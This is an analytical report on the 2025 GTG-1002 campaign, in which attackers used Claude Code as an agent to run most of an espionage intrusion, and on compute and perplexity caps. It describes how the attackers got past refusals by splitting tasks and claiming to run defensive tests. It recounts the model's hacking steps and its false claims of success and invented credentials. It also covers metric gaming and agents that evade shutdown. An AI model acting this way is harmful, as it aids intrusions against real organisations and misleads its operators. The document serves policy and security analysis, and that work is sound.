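# The AI-run cyber espionage campaigns reported in 2025 and the case for capping AI capability

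## Background: how intrusions work, what coding agents do and what a training limit would forbid

AI-run cyber espionage is the theft of information from computer networks by attackers who leave most of the technical work to an AI model. It drew wide attention in November 2025, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude this way against about 30 organisations. In the same month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement that would ban training any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Such a limit would apply only to future models. If models already in use can run most of an intrusion, the limit may come too late to prevent that harm, or may have to be lower than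 MIRI proposed.

### How an intrusion proceeds

An intrusion is a series of steps, each of which depends on what the attackers learned in the one before. They begin by choosing a target. A spy service picks a ministry or a chip maker for the information it holds, while many criminals attack whoever turns out to be vulnerable. The next step is reconnaissance, in which the attackers list the organisation's internet-facing machines, probe each one to learn which programs and versions it runs, and collect staff names and email addresses. The probing rarely raises an alarm, because every machine on the internet receives such probes all day.

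The attackers then look for a way in. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, or in how someone has configured it, that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of the flaw. Attackers often use flaws that the program's maker has already announced and fixed, because some owners have not installed the fix. A flaw that the maker does not know about (a "zero-day") is worth much more and takes much more skill to find. Attackers can also get in without exploiting a software flaw, by sending a convincing email that tricks an employee into giving up a password.

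The first machine that attackers compromise seldom holds the data they want. They search it for credentials, which include passwords, the scrambled forms in which systems store passwords, and the keys programs use to identify themselves to one another. They then use these credentials to log in to other machines as if they were staff, which security specialists call lateral movement, and try to gain administrator rights on each one. A login with a genuine password looks like ordinary work, so good credentials are often more useful than clever code at this stage. When the attackers reach the databases or mailboxes they want, they copy the contents and send them out, preferably in small amounts or disguised as normal traffic. Many leave a hidden account so that they can return.

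Espionage and extortion have nearly all of this in common and differ at the end. Spies want to keep collecting information, so they stay hidden, sometimes for years. Extortionists have to tell the victim about the break-in, because they make money by encrypting files and selling the key, or by threatening to publish what they took. They may need only a few days' access. The public record of espionage is thinner as a result, since its victims learn of a break-in only if a defender notices it, or if a company whose product the spies used does.

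Software has long automated many of the individual steps of an intrusion. Scanners map thousands of machines in minutes, and free collections of ready-made exploits let a beginner attack a known flaw with one command. But people still had to connect the steps. They had to decide which of the scanner's findings were worth investigating, rewrite an exploit that failed on a particular version of the target software, and realise that a password in one file would open a database somewhere else.

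### Coding agents, scaffolding and the Model Context Protocol

A coding agent can take over that joining work. A language model alone receives text and produces text. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is a model connected to tools, so that it can write and run code and act on the results over many steps. A user states a goal, and the model generates a request for an action, such as running a command. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the output to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model produces a message that the task is finished or the software stops it. A programmer can use the loop to fix a failing test, but it works equally well for trying one input after another against a web server, with or without the owner's permission.

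The ordinary software in that description is the scaffolding. It may be a few dozen lines long, or a large system that divides a job among several copies of the model, keeps records on disk (a model can take in only so much text at once), repeats failed steps and asks a person for approval at chosen points. Better scaffolding gets more out of the same model with no further training, so any measure of a model's ability depends on the scaffolding used. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) therefore gives two sets of forecasts for agents' scores on tests of software engineering, hacking exercises and AI research, one assuming modest effort on scaffolds, tools and prompts and the other assuming high effort.

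Connecting a model to each new tool used to take custom code. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections. A programmer wraps a tool, such as a calendar, a database or a network scanner, in a small program called a server. The server lists its operations, with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it needs, and the scaffolding gives this list to the model. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, the scaffolding passes it to the server and brings back the result. Any agent that follows the standard can work with any server that does, so an attacker can wrap an existing scanner and password-cracking program once, attach both to one company's model, and later attach them to a rival's.

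### Training compute and a cap on it

A model acquires its general abilities in training, and the proposals for international limits start with training. In the first of its two main stages, pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, or word fragment, in a huge amount of text. The second stage, post-training, consists increasingly of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

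Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into this, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

since each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text would thus need about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. An inspector can also count from the hardware side. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, performs roughly 5 × 10^14 operations a second at half its peak speed, so a thousand of them deliver 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

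A capability cap is any agreed limit on how able AI systems may become, however that ability is measured. The most developed form is a compute cap, which forbids anyone to train a model with more than a stated amount of training compute. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and large runs need thousands of expensive chips that are hard to hide. But a model's capability depends on much besides training compute. A compute cap also doesn't restrict the use of a finished model, and an intruder running one needs very little computation compared with training. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 70-billion-parameter model could process a million tokens with about one six-millionth of the computation used to train it.

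### What the MIRI agreement would forbid

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 whose main provision was a global compute cap. The most detailed proposal for such a cap now comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives the same thresholds and adds a ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Without that ban, a developer could keep improving one of the roughly 30 models that, by the estimate MIRI cites, had already passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, instead of training a new one.

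In the monitored band, the developer would give a new international technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to agree before the run began, and the body could halt it midway. The body could also authorise specialised runs, such as those for narrow medical purposes. To make this verifiable, states would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24, so someone with a small hidden cluster could carry out an unapproved run in the monitored band but would be very slow to reach the level of the outright ban.

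Capping training compute would not by itself cap ability, because algorithmic progress (better methods and data) lets developers reach a given ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute required falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, in a little over four years. Progress can also be sudden. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into training methods that make general-purpose models much stronger or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it.

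Existing models would stay in use, since one of the agreement's aims is to preserve current AI applications. The authors regulate training and not the running of models because, they argue, the halt has to come before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, they write, governments would have to control its use as well, which would take "more invasive measures". The design therefore assumes that no model trained so far is dangerous enough to need such controls.

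Whether hacking by today's models upsets that presupposition depends partly on the agreement's purpose. Scher and colleagues list wide-scale cyberattacks among the risks of advanced AI that humanity could probably survive. They worry mainly about a system that escapes human control, and they treat protection against misuse as a further benefit of a halt. They do expect a period in which AI systems can attack critical infrastructure before AI has helped to harden it. MIRI's sketch of a path to adoption begins with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Espionage against companies and ministries does not appear there by name.

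The thresholds are provisional. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces a particularly dangerous system, and they chose low numbers because they judge that setting them too high would be far worse than setting them too low. Under the agreement, the technical body would test new models and revise the thresholds based on the results, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Its head could make emergency changes lasting up to thirty days. The thresholds could therefore be lowered if tests showed that hacking ability arises below 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will to adopt any part of the agreement is missing.

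### Limits stated in perplexity

A different yardstick came from inside the industry a year later. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that most other techniques only harness what this process has produced. Perplexity measures the prediction directly. One takes text that the model has not seen in training, notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. The average is the loss, or log-perplexity:

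loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token), over the T tokens of the text; perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures the loss on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. That is a perplexity of about 2.7 if the loss uses natural logarithms.

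Under Pachocki's plan, developers would commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each step up. This proposal is much less detailed than MIRI's fifteen articles. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

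A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a compute cap, which is that more efficient training does not weaken it. Under a compute cap, a developer that finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a third of the operations can train a better one. A perplexity limit would not allow this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pseudonymous commenter Tenobrus, who prefers perplexity for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. However, an inspector enforcing a perplexity limit cannot work from chips and running time, and needs access to the model and a test text that all developers accept.

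Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the disclosure and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but objects that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of general ability. The report also says that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. This gap is serious for hacking because, by Kaplan's description, models learn to write code during reinforcement learning. MIRI's separate limit on post-training at least addresses it.

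Kaplan also thinks the measure is too easy to cheat, because a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to catch crude tricks like this and are less sure about subtle ones. They also worry about overhang, the accumulation of better training methods that companies discover but are not yet allowed to use. These methods could leak to other developers, or let a company that abandoned the limit catch up quickly. They still favour the proposal as a first standard that others could add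 to.

It is uncertain how much a perplexity limit would slow AI progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose pretraining was equally good. Their general ability still rose about half as fast as that of the best open models overall (52 per cent, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75). If the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov considers far from given, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace. It might do less, since companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers that shift a danger in itself because he thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

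Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. None of these measures tests hacking specifically.

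## Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign

Almost everything the public knows about this campaign comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. Anthropic published its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, in November 2025. Anthropic says that in mid-September it detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group", its label for people it catches abusing AI). It attributes the group to the Chinese state but has disclosed only part of its evidence. The roughly 30 targets, in several countries, included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says it "validated a handful of successful intrusions" but does not name the victims.

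Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave more detail under oath on 17 December 2025. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). According to Graham, most of the attempted break-ins failed. Automated monitoring flagged the activity within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and human investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. Meanwhile, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Two weeks is a long time here, because in Anthropic's examples Claude completed a single stage of an intrusion in a few hours.

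### How the attackers built the system

The attackers built a framework around Claude Code that ran many copies of the model at once. After an operator entered a target, the framework split the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude, which Anthropic calls sub-agents. It recorded what each one found, used the findings to write the next requests, and could resume a campaign after a break of days.

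Anthropic reports that the attackers used ordinary tools, nearly all of them open-source and used daily by professional security testers. These included network scanners, password crackers, and programs for attacking databases and analysing software. The attackers connected them to Claude through Model Context Protocol servers. Their own programming went into those connections and the framework, and Anthropic found little custom malware.

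Breaking up the work also hid its purpose, since each job looked legitimate on its own. Graham testified that the attackers spread the jobs over many accounts. The attackers also told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing for a legitimate firm.

Anthropic concludes that hacking ability increasingly comes from combining common tools, and that attacks of this kind could therefore spread quickly. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, put more weight on the skill involved. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he calls the framework the hardest part of the system and says that people built it. Both can be right if a framework is hard to build the first time but easy to copy afterwards. That seems to be what happened. Ten months later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that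 free, downloadable attack frameworks now reproduce much of the same scaffolding.

The November report is less clear about how much of the planning Claude did. One passage describes Claude as the orchestrator, which breaks a complex attack into tasks for its sub-agents. The next describes it as an "execution engine" that performs specific actions on the operators' instructions, while the framework's own logic keeps track of the attack and moves it from phase to phase. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a program can fix the order of the phases and leave the model to plan within each. But the attack is weaker evidence of the model's ability if the plan was in the attackers' code than if the model made the plan itself.

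### The six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases and writes that Claude worked more independently as the campaign progressed, while people kept control of a few decisions.

In the first phase, target selection, the operators chose the organisations and entered them into the framework, which set Claude to work on several at the same time. Claude contributed very little to this phase. Entering a target was also the order to begin, so there was no separate approval.

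Claude worked almost alone in the reconnaissance phase. It catalogued each target's systems, examined how users logged in to them and noted possible weaknesses, partly through a web browser. It kept the findings on each target separate. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the victim's internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases. For other targets, it listed hundreds of services. The operators read the results and decided what to do next.

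Anthropic's statements differ on at what point in the attack that decision came. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude would return a list of the assets it had found and would not start penetration testing until a person had reviewed the list. In the report's worked example of the third phase, however, Claude goes from scanning to a finished exploit without stopping.

That third phase was the discovery and testing of vulnerabilities. In the example, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, researched how attackers exploit flaws of that type, wrote its own exploit and confirmed that it would work by getting the target's system to send back a signal. It then wrote a report, which an operator read before approving the attack. Claude used the exploit to get in and began exploring from the inside. Anthropic says Claude's part of this sequence took one to four hours and the operator's took two to ten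 minutes. The operator's approval covered only the entry, since Claude had already tested the flaw on the target's live system.

Once inside, Claude collected credentials and used them to move through the network. It took passwords and digital certificates from internal services and configuration files, tried them on other systems, and worked out which systems each one opened and with what privileges. Anthropic describes the human role in this fourth phase in two ways. In its general description, operators had to authorise any use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, but in its description of the phase itself, they reviewed the credentials and gave permission only for "particularly sensitive systems". Under the second version, Claude could have entered many ordinary machines without human approval.

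Anthropic reported that Claude acted most independently in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, the operators directed Claude to search databases, extract data, identify proprietary information and sort it by intelligence value. In the second timed example, also from this phase, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details and password hashes, and identified the accounts with the most privileges. It then created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the results, sorted them and wrote a summary. This took two to six hours. An operator then spent five to twenty minutes reading the summary and approving the final set of data to take.

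Human review came oddly late for an approval, after Claude had already created the hidden account and downloaded the data to what Anthropic calls a "local system". If that system belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim, and the operator was deciding only what to keep. Elsewhere Anthropic does describe this last decision as one about the "scope and retention" of stolen data.

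The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside all the others. Claude kept structured notes on the services, credentials and data it had found and on the methods that had worked. These notes let one operator take over from another or restart an interrupted campaign. Anthropic lists no human task or approval for this phase. It has some evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. If so, people continued at least some of the intrusions after Claude's part had ended.

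### The figures and their basis

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical" work and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. Tactical work appears to mean the technical execution of the attack, rather than choosing targets and approving steps. Anthropic says it based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it does not show the calculation. Security researchers have since disputed what the percentage measures. Anthropic's shorter web post of the same title (2025) adds that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign.

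In the two timed examples, the operators account for about 3 to 5 per cent of the combined hours, pairing the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other. This share is smaller than the general estimate, possibly because the examples leave out the checking of doubtful results and the repair of failed runs. Anthropic does not say whether the times are averages, ranges over several intrusions or a reconstruction of typical ones. Hours are also a poor measure of contribution, since ten minutes spent deciding which ministry to break into may matter more than four hours of scanning.

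At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's web post first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, which was too high by a factor of several hundred or more, and Anthropic corrected it the next day. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person at a keyboard, and Anthropic treats it as proof that the model was working autonomously and not answering an operator's questions one at a time. The rate does show that software was sending the requests, but it doesn't show how good the model's decisions were, because a simple script can send requests just as fast.

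Anthropic reports that in the fifth phase Claude took in far more data than it produced as text, and infers that the model was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a human reader. This is reasonable evidence of what Claude was doing, though it doesn't show whether the analysis was any good.

Anthropic's Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that, by a preliminary estimate, Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. Klein, also of Anthropic, gave a similar figure of about ten people, and said the company calls the campaign neither fully automatic nor fully agentic because it still needed an operator.

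### The errors and blind spots that Anthropic reports

Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company gives no error rate, and its wording varies from "occasionally" for invented credentials in the web post to "frequently" for hallucinations in Graham's written testimony, so readers can't tell what share of Claude's findings the operators had to discard.

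False reports of success also affect how to interpret the 80 to 90 per cent figure. If a model tries a hundred credentials and reports ten successes, six of them false, it has done a lot of work by any count of requests, but much of that work is worthless until someone checks it.

Graham also said that the campaign could not progress without a human operator at certain points and that it produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Claude applied known methods to many targets at once. The lack of new techniques offers limited reassurance, because known methods were enough to get into some of the organisations.

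Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, but says the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". That may well be right, since other companies sold capable coding agents at the time, but Anthropic is guessing because it does not have the records for those products.

### What a developer's case report can establish

The report is a company's case study of the misuse of its own product, based on records that only the company holds. Those records are excellent for some purposes. A coding agent's log would normally contain the instructions it received, the commands it issued, the output that came back and the time of each exchange. With such a log, an investigator can follow an attack step by step, see where the system waited for a person, and often tell from the output whether a login succeeded. The records also show when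 the attackers worked. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. A victim's investigators would see traces of the break-in but not the conversation between the operators and the model, so an AI developer is better placed than anyone outside the attackers' group to say what the AI did.

The logs don't cover anything the attackers did elsewhere. If an operator fixed an exploit by hand, or used a rival company's model for part of the job, Anthropic would not see it, and its estimate of the human share would be too low. The logs also show a victim's network only through the output of the attackers' tools. Anthropic does not explain how it validated the successful intrusions or whether any victim confirmed one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, regards the campaign as apparently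 the first known case of AI systems autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets outside a test. But IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* also says that the operation's impact is unknown.

If Anthropic's account is broadly accurate, this one case shows that by September 2025 a commercial model with suitable scaffolding could carry out most of the technical steps of an intrusion against at least some real organisations. This is the report's most important finding for the question of a training limit, and it holds whether the model's true share of the work was 90 per cent or 60. However, Anthropic refers only to "Claude" and never names the version, so readers cannot look up how much training went into it, which they need to know to assess a limit.

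A single case cannot show how common such attacks are, and Anthropic chose this one because it was extreme. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later Anthropic study, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score out of 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. GTG-1002 scored 100, and the average was 46.8. Only 54 of the 832 had used Claude for lateral movement, which was routine in the GTG-1002 campaign. Yet the group's range of techniques was unremarkable. It used 30 of the techniques in a standard public catalogue, which was more than the median of 16 but fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because it had an agent link the techniques into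 a continuous operation.

That study is better evidence that the case was unusual than that the original account was right. Anthropic designed the score, applied it to its own records and included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Anthropic says in its September 2026 report that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse". Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that the report gives no overall figures for the misuse Anthropic detects. Without a total, nobody outside the company can calculate a rate from the published cases.

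Anthropic had an interest in both downplaying and exaggerating the campaign. It had to admit that attackers got past its safeguards and used its product to break into government agencies, which a company is unlikely to invent. But saying that a model did the work of ten hackers also makes the model look very capable, and Anthropic sells that model to defenders. In its report, Anthropic urges security teams to adopt AI and uses the case to defend the continued release of such systems. Graham used the hearing to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. These interests don't make the account false, but they are a reason to trust its sequence of events more than adjectives such as "unprecedented".

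The many retellings add little evidence because they go back to the same document. Smith (2025), in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, attributes each claim to the company. The House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), calls the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", a more cautious label than Anthropic's, but it also draws on Anthropic's findings. By June 2026, some of the literature had dropped this caution. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) states that the campaign "settled a question that had been theoretical until then", and it too relies on Anthropic for its account of the campaign.

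The report also does not measure the attackers' uplift, meaning how much more they achieved with AI than they would have without it. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same handful of organisations by its usual methods, perhaps more slowly or with more staff. A fair comparison would need the group's earlier results against similar targets, which Anthropic does not have. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign, but wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done. Graham's figure of a ten-person team is the closest Anthropic has come to an answer, but the company has not explained how it arrived at the number.

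## How much of the campaign the AI carried out

Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work is the most quoted figure from the affair, but sources differ on what it is a percentage of. Anthropic's full report applies it to "tactical work", while its shorter web post applies it to the whole campaign. Logan Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security two more versions. In the hearing, he applied it to the work that had previously required humans. In his written statement, he applied it to the campaign's tasks, with people reviewing Claude's output and directing it in the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies it to the effort that goes into an intrusion.

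In the full report, Claude's 80 to 90 per cent is a share of tactical work, while the operators' 10 to 20 per cent is a share of total effort. The two add up to 100 only if all the effort was tactical. If the operators' work of choosing targets, planning and approving made up a fifth of the total, for example, Claude's share of the whole would be 64 to 72 per cent and the human share about a third.

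### Counting requests, steps and hours

Actions are the simplest thing to count. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, while humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic. Six decisions would be only 0.6 per cent of even a thousand requests, so by this measure Claude did more than 99 per cent of the work. Anthropic used the volume of requests in its estimate of Claude's share, but it can't simply have divided one number by the other.

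A count of steps comes much closer to Anthropic's figure. In its two timed examples, Anthropic lists 23 steps for Claude and four for the operator, who twice reviews the findings and twice gives approval. Claude's share is therefore 85 per cent. The match may be a coincidence, since Anthropic doesn't mention counting steps. Such a count can also be arbitrary. Developing a chain of exploits and writing a summary each count as one step, though the first takes far more skill, and dividing Claude's work into smaller steps would raise its share.

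Elapsed time gives a range. For each example,

human share = operator's time ÷ (operator's time + Claude's time).

Anthropic doesn't say which of the operator's times go with which of Claude's, so several combinations are possible.

| Combination | Finding and exploiting a flaw | Stealing a database |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest human time, longest Claude time | 2 min and 4 h: 0.8% | 5 min and 6 h: 1.4% |
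| Both shortest | 2 min and 1 h: 3.2% | 5 min and 2 h: 4.0% |
| Both longest | 10 min and 4 h: 4.0% | 20 min and 6 h: 5.3% |
| Longest human time, shortest Claude time | 10 min and 1 h: 14.3% | 20 min and 2 h: 14.3% |

Together, the two examples occupy Claude for 3 to 10 hours and the operator for 7 to 30 minutes, so the human share is between about 1 and 14 per cent. Most of that range is below the 10 to 20 per cent that Anthropic estimates for the whole campaign, but the gap isn't large. To account for 10 to 20 per cent of the time, the operator would need to work for 20 to 45 minutes in the fastest case and 67 to 150 minutes in the slowest. That means between 13 minutes and two hours of extra work per target, and testing credentials that Claude had made up could easily take that long.

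Measuring who did the work by time has the odd effect of lowering a model's share when it works faster. If Claude had finished the first example in half an hour instead of an hour, and the operator had still taken ten minutes, the operator's share of the time would have risen from 14 per cent to 25 per cent without the operator doing any more work.

### Who made the decisions

The campaign looks much less autonomous when judged by who made the major decisions. People chose every target and, according to Anthropic's general description, approved every escalation, except possibly some lateral movement. Claude made far more choices, but they were small ones, such as which service to probe next and which password to try where.

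The control an approval gives depends on what the approver can check. An operator who spends two minutes on the results of several hours' work can't repeat the analysis and will mostly accept or reject Claude's recommendation. Jacob Klein's account of human review between steps suggests closer supervision. CyberScoop also counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checks the output or sends Claude back to do more.

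It is also unclear whether Claude needed these approvals. Graham wrote that the human operator was a fundamental requirement, explaining that the models asked for permission before going further. But they may have asked because the attackers designed the framework that way. Spies have reason to keep such a step even if the software could work without it, since a clumsy break-in at a foreign ministry can expose a whole operation. Claude's false reports are better evidence that the approvals were needed, because a system that acted on invented credentials would waste time and might set off alarms.

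The group's office hours also suggest that people stayed closely involved in the work. Graham said the operators took lunch breaks. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified at the same hearing, warned that AI agents let attackers work without stopping for food or sleep, but this group seems to have made little use of that ability. If the logs cover Claude's actions as well as the operators' instructions, the system seldom ran for long without an operator present.

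### The work outside the count

None of these counts includes the human work of building the framework, which Klein considered the hardest part. Once the framework existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button. People also had to set up servers, connect the tools and, according to Graham, run a private network that hid where the requests came from. IAPS concludes that Claude Code could not have run such operations without the custom scaffolding, and calls the resulting system "semi-autonomous".

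Anthropic has not disclosed how long the framework took to build, but that time could matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that three people spent a month on it, or about 480 hours. Spread over 30 targets, that is 16 hours per target, more than the 3 to 10 hours that Claude spends in the two examples, so people would have put in most of the hours. If the group used the same framework against 300 targets, the figure would fall to 1.6 hours each. Any estimate of the effort behind this campaign should therefore include building the framework. That work adds much less to the effort of the next campaign, especially now that free frameworks do much of the same job.

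The remaining reading is that the figure measures skilled labour saved. If one operator replaced a team of about ten, as Klein and Graham estimate, the saving was 90 per cent. That is the top of Anthropic's range, and it is close to what Graham meant by work that had previously required humans. This reading is the most useful and also the hardest to check. Anthropic does not say how skilled the ten people would be or how long they would need. It also does not say how many operators the group had, though it mentions in its report that operators handed work over to one another.

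### The objections of Tentler and Easterly

The security researcher Dan Tentler doubted the account. Ordinary users of these models run into refusals and invented answers, and he asked why attackers would get results that nobody else can.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure is the share of the work Claude did, not its success rate. Most of the break-ins failed, and Claude made up results for the attackers as it does for other users. Attackers can tolerate unreliability better than most users, since a failed attempt often does them little harm. They got past Claude's refusals by lying about their purpose and splitting up the work, which someone with an honest question has no reason to do.

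Legitimate users with good scaffolding were getting results too. A month before Anthropic's disclosure, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) reported in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that the AI company XBOW had reached first place on the American leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies reward people for reporting flaws. Coates told the House committee about a Stanford test on a live network in which an AI agent did better than nine out of ten professional testers, and 82 per cent of the flaws it reported were valid. These results weaken Tentler's premise that nobody else could get such work out of a model. They do not confirm Anthropic's account, because an intrusion involves more than finding flaws with permission.

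Jen Easterly's objection is harder to answer. Easterly asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had hallucinated and how often people had to step in. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, goes further in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Mitrokotsa doubts the 90 per cent figure, describes the operation as a "hybrid model" under human direction, and thinks existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies.

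Scripts could do most of the individual tasks but would struggle to connect them. A scanner can list a thousand services and a script can try a password on each, but someone has to read what one tool found on a particular network and adapt the next tool to those findings. Guru and colleagues found that the group stood out for having Claude do this, choosing in real time what to do next and what data to collect. In Live Science, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but their largely self-driven orchestration frightening.

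This answers only some of what Easterly asked. The web post's figure of four to six decision points covers only critical decisions and leaves out routine corrections. Easterly also asked for prompts, code samples and failures, but Anthropic's report contains no prompts or code. A proper answer would measure the AI's contribution by comparing the hours and successes of two equally skilled teams attacking the same test networks, one using ordinary scripts and the other using the agent.

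### A stricter standard of autonomy

Some researchers reserve the word "autonomous" for systems far more independent than this one. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 IAPS report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, defines such an agent as one that can operate across the full attack lifecycle "without meaningful human direction", at the level of today's top criminal or state-affiliated hackers. At a minimum, the agent must be able to do roughly what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to a million dollars. It must be able to attack well-defended networks undetected for weeks or longer. It must also sustain itself by setting up its own infrastructure, coordinating its copies, obtaining computing power and money, evading shutdown and improving its own methods.

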